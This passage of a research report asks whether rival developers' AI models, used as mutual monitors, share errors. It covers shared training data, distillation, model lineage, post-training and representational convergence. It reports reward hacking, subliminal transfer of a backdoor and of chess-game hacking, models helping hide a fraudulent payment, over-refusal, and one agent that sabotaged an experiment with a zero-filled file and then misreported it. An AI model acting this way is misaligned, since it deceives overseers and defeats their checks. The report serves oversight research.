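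Even similar descriptions are weak evidence of shared data. OpenAI and SpacexAI explain the purposes of their synthetic data in nearly identical words, down to the order of a six-item list. Most likely, one company's staff borrowed the other's wording or both worked from the same draft. In either case, we would learn nothing about the data.

Outsiders can partly check what developers train on. Crawlers such as ClaudeBot identify themselves, so website owners could pool their server logs to see how often rival crawlers fetch the same pages, though a visit does not prove that the page was kept after filtering. Researchers can also test whether a model completes a distinctive passage when given its opening. Success suggests that the passage was in the training data, but failure is only weak evidence that it was absent, because models do not memorise most of their training data.

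Full compliance with the EU form would help more. If every developer listed its top 10 per cent of domains, anyone could compare the lists to see whether the companies draw on the same sites. The comparison would still miss licensed archives, private user data and the effect of filtering, because the European Commission designed the form largely to help copyright holders rather than to measure how similar two corpora are.

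## How many independent lines of models are there?

Rival companies' models can also resemble each other because one descends from another. Developers often start a new model from an existing one, or train it on an existing model's outputs. A count of independent lineages therefore depends on which models descend from which, and on what each kind of descent passes on.

### Ways to descend from another model

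Some companies publish their models' weights, the values set during training. Anyone can then fine-tune such a model, which means training it further. The new model keeps everything the base model learned, including its errors, except what fine-tuning overwrites.

Developers also compress models. In quantisation, the most common method, they store each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. They try to keep the model's behaviour the same, so its flaws usually survive too. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, and the merged model can inherit something from each parent. Merging usually works only if the parents share a base model.

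Distillation copies no weights. The student learns whatever the teacher's outputs reveal, and may miss any behaviour that those outputs never show.

Successive versions from one company can be related in any of these ways. The company might continue training the old model, or pretrain a new one and train it further on the old one's outputs. OpenAI reports using outputs from three GPT-5 models to train GPT-6 Astra, so Astra descends from them at least by distillation. Companies seldom disclose whether two versions also share a base model, and readers can't infer this from a new version number.

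### Family trees on Hugging Face

Open models have the best lineage records. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where uploaders can tag a model with the name of its parent. The paper uses these tags to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's base model, but only two of those had descendants of their own.

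Some models have far more fine-tuned children than others. Laufer and colleagues counted about 191,000 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, and about 120 million pairs of siblings. Two fine-tuned models picked at random therefore have about a 1 in 150 chance of sharing an immediate parent, the same as if 150 parents had each produced an equal number of them. Many parents were themselves fine-tuned from a common base, so descent is even more concentrated among the original base models. These figures include image generators and other models that could never serve as monitors.

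Models in the same family also had more similar descriptions, and siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. But the comparison covered details such as licence, language and task, so it does not show that siblings make the same mistakes. The measurements of wrong answers described earlier are better evidence on this question, and they show only a modest family effect.

Download records show which models people choose. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, counting each user at most once a day per model. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team accounted for 14 per cent of recent downloads of models less than a year old. The concentration of downloads had fallen for years but began to rise again in 2025.

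That 14 per cent understates how much people rely on the two developers. Lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models, was the most popular uploader in the same period, with 16.4 per cent. Two of the ten most downloaded new models were compressed versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Quantised models rose from 1.1 per cent of downloads in 2023 to 12.2 per cent in 2025, while merged models fell from 3.8 to 1.3 per cent. A company that chose two monitors from different uploaders could easily get two versions of the same model.

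### Tests of descent

Family trees built from tags depend on uploaders tagging their models correctly, and even careful documentation can be wrong. PolyPythia is a set of small research models, some of which were supposed to have started from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that those models' starting weights were not different, and had to train replacements.

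Anyone can compare the weights of two open models that have the same layout. Networks that start from different random weights normally end up with almost no correlation between weights in the same position, even if they behave alike. In a layer with a million weights, chance would produce correlations of around 0.001, so a correlation of 0.1 would be strong evidence of a common origin. Quantisation and light fine-tuning leave most of the correlation intact.

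Comparing weights can still fail to show that two models are related. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the network's internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour. An investigator would have to find the matching order before comparing the weights. Extensive further training also makes the similarity harder to detect. Comparing weights can't detect distillation at all, because a model trained on another model's outputs has its own weights.

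Outsiders can study closed models only through their outputs. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a link between models than shared correct answers, and the nearly identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 are hard to explain without one. But outputs rarely show what the link is. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have been distilled from ChatGPT, or it may have been trained on web pages where people posted ChatGPT's answers. The best evidence of distillation is usually in the server logs of the company that runs the teacher model, which outsiders can't inspect.

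### Accusations of distillation between companies

In 2026, American developers began publishing claims based on such logs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
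| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence, and that industry partners corroborated some of its findings. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

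OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek in a letter to a US House committee that month. The letter describes a shift from copying models' reasoning towards combining synthetic data, data cleaning and training on preferences, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. On 8 September, US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

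The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's claims when CNN published *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Alibaba did not answer the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian attributes the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and points out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, so Tian's point does not settle whether Alibaba used Claude without permission.

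Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The agencies' advisory adds to the evidence that some distillation took place, but the public evidence does not show how many of the exchanges were used in training or how much they changed any model.

The alleged 16 million exchanges would be a small part of a pretraining corpus. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, or 0.16 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus. They could matter far more in post-training, where developers use much less data.

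The alleged use of Claude as a grader is especially relevant to whether the models can check each other. If DeepSeek rewarded its model for answers that Claude rated highly, the model would have learned to produce such answers, including some with mistakes that Claude had missed. Claude would then be a poor choice to monitor it.

Distillation may also copy skills without copying restraint. Anthropic expects distilled models to lose many of Claude's safeguards. In the 2026 fraud scenario, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 tampered with records far more often than any Claude model did. That result doesn't show whether Moonshot distilled Claude, but if it did, the two models still behaved differently.

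### Hidden traits in unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait that nobody can see in the teacher's outputs. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls.
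2. They ask it to continue short lists of random-looking numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about owls. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A student model often names its teacher's favourite animal. When Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, the student answered "cat" 87 per cent of the time with one fine-tuning method but only 3 per cent with another.

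The successful method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called its rank. The other method, full fine-tuning, can change every weight. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded from similar results that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA. They also found that it depended on context. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, one student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the introductory prompt used in training but in only 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model.

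Later work contradicts the claim that the effect needs LoRA. Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model with full fine-tuning, and Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning mainly needs far more data. But the effect is sensitive to training choices, so one failed attempt to produce it doesn't show that a pair of models is safe from it.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on traits more worrying than a love of cats, starting with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained student models on its number lists. The students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names.

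In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess against a computer opponent it could beat only by hacking the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Control students, trained on numbers from teachers the researchers had not pushed towards cheating, tried to hack in at most 7.3 per cent. Each student's rate comes from only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher tried to hack in at least half of theirs.

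Those students were trained on both the numbers and the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at each step. When Dubiński and colleagues supplied only the numbers, passing on the backdoor took 50 times as many lists, and the student answered women's names in French at most 17 per cent of the time.

### Relatives and strangers

Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues reported no subliminal learning between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes tests between Qwen and OLMo, an open American model. Qwen students trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers chose dogs 5.2 per cent of the time, down from 10.1 per cent before training, and also chose cats and tigers less often. When OLMo students trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers, none of the three preferences rose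 by more than 1.3 percentage points.

Tang and colleagues ran many more combinations to look for weaker effects. They used Pythia and OLMo models whose training histories are public, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher with no implanted preference. The table's middle column gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did. The last column gives those students' median rise in the probability of naming that animal.

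| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
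| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Unrelated models can pass on a preference through numbers, but the effect is usually weak. There are exceptions, and the largest rise between Pythia models with different starting weights and orders of training text was 61 points. However, the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student model's ability to use language.

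Skills may be harder to pass to a model from another line. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters. A Qwen student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent accuracy at counting letters in the best setup. Nvidia's Nemotron, trained on a Qwen teacher's answers, stayed at about 9.5 per cent, although it reached 80.9 per cent when trained directly on the task.

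Related models lose their advantage in passing on traits when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text while the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In a related test, they removed animal names from the tokens the student learned from, and almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the signal between unrelated models was therefore in the probabilities of animal words. A company that distils a rival's model through its public service usually receives text, not full probabilities, so the weaker results for number lists are probably a better guide to that case.

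Ordinary text can transmit more than numbers can. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model that favours, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and the researchers remove any answer that appears to reveal the preference. Student models from other families can still acquire the preference from the remaining answers. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces of it in those answers, which people and AI judges could often identify. In another experiment, researchers passed on a preference by using a model only to select examples from an existing dataset, not to write them.

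For closely related models, these results mean that removing suspicious text from the training data is not a reliable defence. If a company uses one model to train another from the same base, the second could inherit a hidden tendency to cheat and then be used to monitor the first. Continued pretraining may not prevent this, since in Tang and colleagues' experiments, preferences passed between versions of a Pythia model saved tens of thousands of training steps apart. For unrelated models, the greater concern is what the teacher's text openly contains, such as its mistakes and style of reasoning, which developers have a better chance of finding.

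Most of this evidence comes from small models and trivial preferences. All five studies also used Qwen models, so the research on how lineage matters depends heavily on one lineage.

### Counting the frontier lines

No public register shows which models began with their own pretraining run. Judging by their statements and released models, at least eleven companies pretrain large general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpacexAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and in China DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Some of these are behind the frontier, and the list omits other developers, so there are roughly ten to fifteen separately pretrained frontier lines. One company may also maintain several lines.

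Anthropic has accused all four of the Chinese companies on that list of distilling Claude. If the accusation is right, their base models are still their own, but their later training is not independent of Anthropic's. OpenAI reports using synthetic data from unnamed third-party models, so the remaining seven may not be entirely independent either.

A count of products gives a much larger number, and even a count of companies can mislead if one company supplies most of the models. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, as Longpre and colleagues did for downloads. Dividing 1 by that sum gives an effective number of suppliers:

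effective number = 1 / Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is supplier i's share. The 12 models in the 2026 tables of sabotage and record tampering came from six developers, but five were versions of Claude, two were GPT models and two were Gemini models. The effective number of developers was therefore only four.

Separate pretraining doesn't make errors independent either. If judges from eleven separate lines had an error correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found between families, they would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At 0.44, the figure within families, they would be equivalent to about 2.0. Unless undisclosed distillation links most of the lines, something other than shared descent must account for most of the correlation in their errors.

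## Do developers train their models in the same way after pretraining?

Post-training could make rival companies' models fail together even if the companies pretrained them separately. The leading developers follow broadly the same steps, and several buy training material from the same suppliers. But each developer also chooses which behaviour to reward, which can make their models behave differently. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* says that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 share a base model, so the newer model's gains came entirely from post-training.

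### Three steps and the flaws they can reward

Most developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers from people or other models. Some of these examples show an assistant declining a dangerous request. A model that generalizes too broadly from them may also refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal. Over-refusal would weaken a mutual check if several companies' monitors all declined to read the same alarming but important transcript.

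Next come ratings. People or an AI judge compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. If raters like answers that agree with them, the model learns flattery, also known as sycophancy. Even a slight preference can have a large effect. In the standard mathematical treatment, training that runs to its optimum gives

new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ),

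where the odds compare a flattering answer with an equally good frank one, p is the probability that a rater prefers the flattering one, and λ is how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

Suppose a model starts out flattering 10 per cent of the time and λ is 0.1. It will end up flattering in about 86 per cent of cases if raters prefer the flattering answer 60 per cent of the time, but in only about 1.5 per cent if they prefer it 45 per cent of the time. Two developers whose raters share a small bias could therefore produce the same large flaw, and a small difference between their raters could lead to very different models.

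*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) suggests that post-training strengthens a tendency toward sycophancy that the pretrained model already has. It compares the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B when the prompt includes somebody's opinion about the answer. The opinion influences both versions through attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. The ten strongest of these heads had more than twice the effect after post-training (0.116 against 0.051). If other companies' pretrained models contain a similar mechanism, training on ratings could amplify it in all of them, but this evidence comes from a single model family.

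A related failure is better documented across developers. In the 2026 fraud scenario, models from all six companies sometimes helped the founder hide his payment. Lynch and colleagues describe one run in which GPT-5.5 replaced the record of the payment with a vague entry and refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. Training on users' approval might encourage this compliance, but the experiment did not test the cause.

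In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that software scores, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The tasks take place in an environment, which is a simulated workplace with a grader attached. In an example from ChinaTalk, the model makes slides in a copy of PowerPoint, and a rubric written with help from human experts determines the reward. For programming, a supplier may buy a company's code from before its engineers fixed some bugs, then check whether the model finds the fixes. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a copy of Excel whose grader compares the model's work with a reference solution.

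This step can produce reward hacking, because a grader measures only part of what the developer wants. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic recreated the attack with a specially trained Claude. These two cases show that the flaw is not limited to one company, but they don't show how common it is.

Developers also rely on the steps to different degrees. According to ChinaTalk, Mistral Large 4 gained most from reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 appears to have gained more from supervised fine-tuning. Two models trained with the same methods could therefore have different main flaws.

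### Companies that supply several developers

A small industry sells ratings, expert answers and environments to AI developers. Forbes' *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* reports that Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing work for American companies and for Chinese ones, including Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance. Industry sources told Forbes that the six largest Chinese AI labs pay American data suppliers about $500 million a year.

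Sharing a supplier matters most when the supplier sells the same product to more than one developer. Forbes describes "off-the-shelf" datasets that suppliers can sell to many buyers, and ChinaTalk says that Chinese developers have reportedly bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. Suppliers have a reason to sell each environment widely and soon, because another sale costs them almost nothing and the environment loses value as models improve.

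If such an environment has a faulty grader, every buyer's model could learn to exploit the same fault. Buyers can inspect and repair the environment, and a model that never finds the fault during training will not learn to exploit it. But Epoch AI notes that developers also use environments as benchmarks. A developer who used the same faulty grader for training and testing would see a high score and might miss the problem.

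Some developers pay for exclusive training environments, which can cost up to four or five times the usual price, according to ChinaTalk. But a supplier that can't resell an environment can still use what it learned to build a similar one for a rival.

Evidence about particular customers is patchy, and many suppliers will not confirm who they work for. ChinaTalk saw data showing that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Lawfare quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which wrote that Surge sells environments to Moonshot AI and Z.ai and that the environments "played a huge part" in improving two of their models. The Lawfare piece argues for restricting such sales, and stressing their importance helps that case.

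### Scale AI, Mercor and the cost of a common supplier

Scale AI was once a leading supplier to several rival developers at the same time. In 2025 Meta invested in it and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Antoine Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google then planned to stop using Scale, because Meta's rivals feared that their plans and methods would leak. Palazzolo and Weinberg's *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* called the deal an enormous opportunity for Surge.

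Leaving Scale did not necessarily make developers' data more independent, because they could all move to the same replacements. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information on one replacement, Mercor. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the first half of 2026 it took in $614 million, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on.

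Mercor hires people such as doctors, lawyers and journalists to write and judge answers. It took on about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor doesn't tell them whose model they are training. If the same people rate answers for two rivals, their tastes could influence both models. A slight shared preference for flattery would then have the effect calculated above.

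In March 2026, a security failure at Mercor exposed several developers at once. Hackers got in through a compromise linked to LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, and allegedly took internal messages and recordings of contractors. Mercor supplied Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta at the time, according to Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach*. Meta suspended all work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor was nonetheless in talks to double its valuation and had bought a startup that designs environments.

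The breach exposed several companies' secrets, but the reports do not show that it caused shared flaws in their models. The hackers apparently copied data. To plant the same flaw in several companies' models, they would have had to alter the data and get it past the buyers' checks. The leak could still make training more alike if rivals learned each other's methods from it. Kommersant also describes lawsuits alleging that Mercor trains its clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor calls the claims against it speculative.

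Training knowledge also spreads without suppliers, through staff who change employers and through published research. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI, and staff who move take with them a sense of what works. In 2023, Stanford researchers introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which lets a developer train a model directly on pairs of rated answers without building a separate model to predict the ratings. Two models trained with the same method may still have different flaws, because the method amplifies whatever the ratings favour, which can differ between developers.

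### Different rules for the same situation

Some developers publish what they want their models to do. Anthropic has a document called Claude's Constitution, and OpenAI has one called the Model Spec. Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini.

Their research scenario, in which a project lead overrules an agent's objection to an experiment, shows what such a document might require of a model. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro planted a file of zeros so that the experiment would appear to succeed but do nothing. It reported that the experiment had run smoothly, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

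Claude's Constitution rules out this conduct by telling Claude not to sabotage assigned tasks or deceive the people it works for, and to behave the same "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". These rules still allow Claude to object openly. Blocking the experiment and telling the team is harder to classify, since it is honest but may still count as sabotage.

No Claude or GPT model hid its interference in this scenario, but neither did Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the published rules may not be the reason. The Claude models also differed widely in how often they interfered openly. Published rules show what a developer is aiming for, which helps outsiders recognise a failure, but they are a poor guide to how often a particular model will fail.

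### Before and after post-training

If post-training makes models more alike, models from different developers should be more similar after it than before. On two benchmarks, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which have been through post-training, than among base models. They suspect that developers used similar instruction data. This is only indirect evidence, though, because they did not compare the same pairs of models before and after post-training.

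*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each post-training step. The average distance between the meanings of their answers, measured with embeddings, was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks. Most of the convergence therefore came from DPO, which trains on ratings. However, the two models became less alike in how they opened and closed their answers and whether they used headings. The Allen Institute for AI developed both models, so they may have converged more than two rivals' models would.

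Qiu and colleagues found a similar split among 18 recent models, most of them small and open. Because all answers to the same request share a topic, the team used the distance between two answers from the same model as a baseline. In overall meaning, answers from the same model were 0.101 apart, answers from different models were 0.176 apart, and random pairs of answers were 0.895 apart. For opening phrases, the distances were 0.068, 0.324 and 0.357 respectively, so answers from different models began almost as differently as random pairs of answers did.

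They also tracked five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The table shows how the distance between families changed on some of their 25 measures. A minus sign means the families became more alike.

| Feature of the answers | Change in distance between models |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning | −10.0% |
| Content, matched sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
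| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Opening phrases | +85.1% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

The first two rows both concern meaning but show opposite trends. The sentence-by-sentence measure agreed better with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.42 for the embeddings), which is a reason to doubt that models are converging in what they say. The changes also reflect new architectures, sizes and pretraining data, so they can't be attributed to post-training alone.

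Post-training has a clearer effect on how much a model repeats itself. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) measured the overlap in vocabulary between a model's answers to open survey questions, where 1 means identical sets of words. The overlap rose from 0.076 for the base version of Qwen3-14B to 0.368 for the post-trained one, and from 0.089 to 0.243 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Models that repeat themselves can still differ from each other, but asking the same model again is less likely to produce a different answer.

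Post-trained models are also similar in that they behave less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, across model families and sizes. This result does not show convergence between developers, because two models could both move away from human behaviour and still behave very differently from each other.

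Most of this evidence concerns the style and content of ordinary answers, and Tieman and Markou found that models whose writing is close in meaning are no more likely to share errors. A better test would measure how often several developers' models err or misbehave together, before and after each post-training step. This is difficult with base models because they continue a text rather than follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues had to show theirs three worked examples before each request, so they used the results only as a rough reference.

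## Does shared behaviour come from the data, the architecture or the task?

Rival companies' models share much of their training text, basic design and training methods, so comparing the finished models can't show which of these makes them fail together. The remedy depends on the cause. If models make the same mistakes because they learned from the same text, a developer could build a more independent monitor by training it on different text. If the cause is the architecture, meaning the layout of the neural network, the monitor would need a different kind of network. If any system that does the task well tends to develop the same weaknesses, neither change would help much.

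Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one factor and holding the others fixed. If the data are responsible, networks with different architectures trained on the same data should make similar mistakes, and networks with the same architecture trained on different data should not. If the architecture is responsible, the results should be reversed. If the task is responsible, mistakes should stay similar in both experiments and diverge only when the task changes.

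### Different networks, same pictures

Vision researchers ran early versions of the first experiment with networks all trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 of them. On average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the test images, compared with 62 per cent if their errors had been independent, which gives an error consistency of about 0.6. Two networks with the group's average accuracy of 75.6 per cent would both fail on about 17 per cent of images, compared with 6 per cent if their errors were independent.

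In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) tested image-recognition networks and people on altered pictures, including line drawings, silhouettes and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They measured error consistency, which is how far two viewers get the same pictures right and wrong beyond what chance would produce. On all three kinds of picture, the networks agreed with each other more than people did. The highest score, 0.79, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. On the pictures with conflicting textures, a network with feedback loops modelled on the primate brain scored 0.71 with a standard network that had none. Pairs of people averaged 0.33 on these pictures, and the standard network scored 0.07 with people.

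That last figure shows that people did not tend to fail on the same pictures as the networks. They would have if the networks had failed together only because some pictures are hard for everybody, so the difficulty must come largely from something the networks share.

It is less clear what causes the shared behaviour. The networks in the 2020 study had the same training images and the same task, and nearly all used convolution, which scans an image for small local patterns. Geirhos and colleagues cite a follow-up that changed the task and found that networks trained without labels made surprisingly similar errors to networks trained with them. That points to the images or convolution as the cause. It doesn't show how language models would behave if one of them were not a transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models.

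### Changing the data and the task separately

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied the other two factors. They compared the networks' representations rather than their errors. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input. Two networks have similar representations if inputs that get similar lists in one also get similar lists in the other.

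They varied the data by training pairs of identical networks on datasets that shared a chosen fraction of their examples. They varied the task by giving both networks the same images, each containing a coloured shape and a digit, and changing what each network learned to name. At one extreme, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the other extreme, both learned to name the combination of shape, digit and colour, which has 800 possible answers.

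Networks developed more similar representations when they shared more data or more of the task, and the effect was strongest when both increased. The data result held for small language models as well as image networks. In the text experiments, however, a "task" was a type of writing, such as stories or computer code, so models that shared more tasks also shared more text. Only the image experiments therefore cleanly separate the effect of the task from that of the data.

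### Do capable models converge on one picture of the world?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious claim, that the differences between models will matter less as the models improve. It proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different architectures, objectives and kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The text and pictures in the training data correspond to the shadows.

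Their main test compares language models with vision models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, the vision model's representations identify the ten most similar pictures. For its caption, the language model's representations identify the ten most similar captions. The score is

alignment = average of (neighbours in common) / 10,

which is 1 if the two models always pick out the same neighbours and about 0.01 if they are unrelated. Better language models scored higher, though the best reached only 0.16. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations.

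Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions, especially as they grow. If they are right, choosing monitors with different architectures or data will do less and less to make them independent. But they leave open whether an alignment score of 0.16 is strong or weak, and they accept that models cannot fully converge if their data contain different information.

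Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some similarity scores rise when representations contain more numbers, and having more layers to compare makes a high score more likely when researchers report only the best-matching pair. The team measured this effect by shuffling which captions went with which pictures and recalculating the scores. After they corrected for chance, most of the convergence disappeared from measures of the representations' overall arrangement, but models still tended to place the same items near each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for picking the best layers could have removed real convergence in the overall arrangement, so whether it exists remains an open question.

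Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test on larger collections. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other cars available. When there are many cars to choose from, the vision model may pick one in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption naming the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine detail. They also found that the trend levels off for recent language models, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it continues if the captions are clean and informative.

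AI systems that check each other would mostly be language models, so comparisons within one kind of data are more relevant here than comparisons between pictures and text. When Koepke and colleagues compared two models trained on the same kind of data, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Their criticism therefore gives little reason to think that rival language models represent text differently.

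### Converging on truth and converging on error

Convergence does no harm when two monitors both recognise sabotage because they understand the code, but it is dangerous when they make the same errors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations do not by themselves show that models have found the same underlying reality. Huh and colleagues hope that scale will reduce false statements if the data are good and varied enough, but they also expect it to make a model's biases reflect those in its data more accurately.

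Training on more data can make two models share a mistake or both avoid it, depending on how common the mistake is in the data. Suppose 60 per cent of the documents on a topic contain the same mistake, and a model learns the mistake only if most of its documents contain it. If two models each learn from one document, chosen independently, both will learn the mistake 36 per cent of the time. If each learns from 101 documents, both will learn it about 96 per cent of the time, even if they have no document in common. If only 40 per cent of documents contained the mistake, two models that each learned from 101 documents would both be right about 96 per cent of the time. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, more data pushes θ, the share of models that fail on a question, towards 0 or 1.

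In this example, a developer gains almost no independence by buying different documents from the same kind of source. To gain more, the developer would need documents that contain different mistakes.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether models' representations are more alike when the models succeed. They gave 800 problems to 14 language models from eight families, then repeated the main comparison with two larger models. Their main measure compares the overall arrangement of two sets of representations on a scale from 0 to 1.

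| Problems | Similarity when most models failed | Similarity when most models succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 800 | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| Mathematics only | 0.76 | 0.89 |

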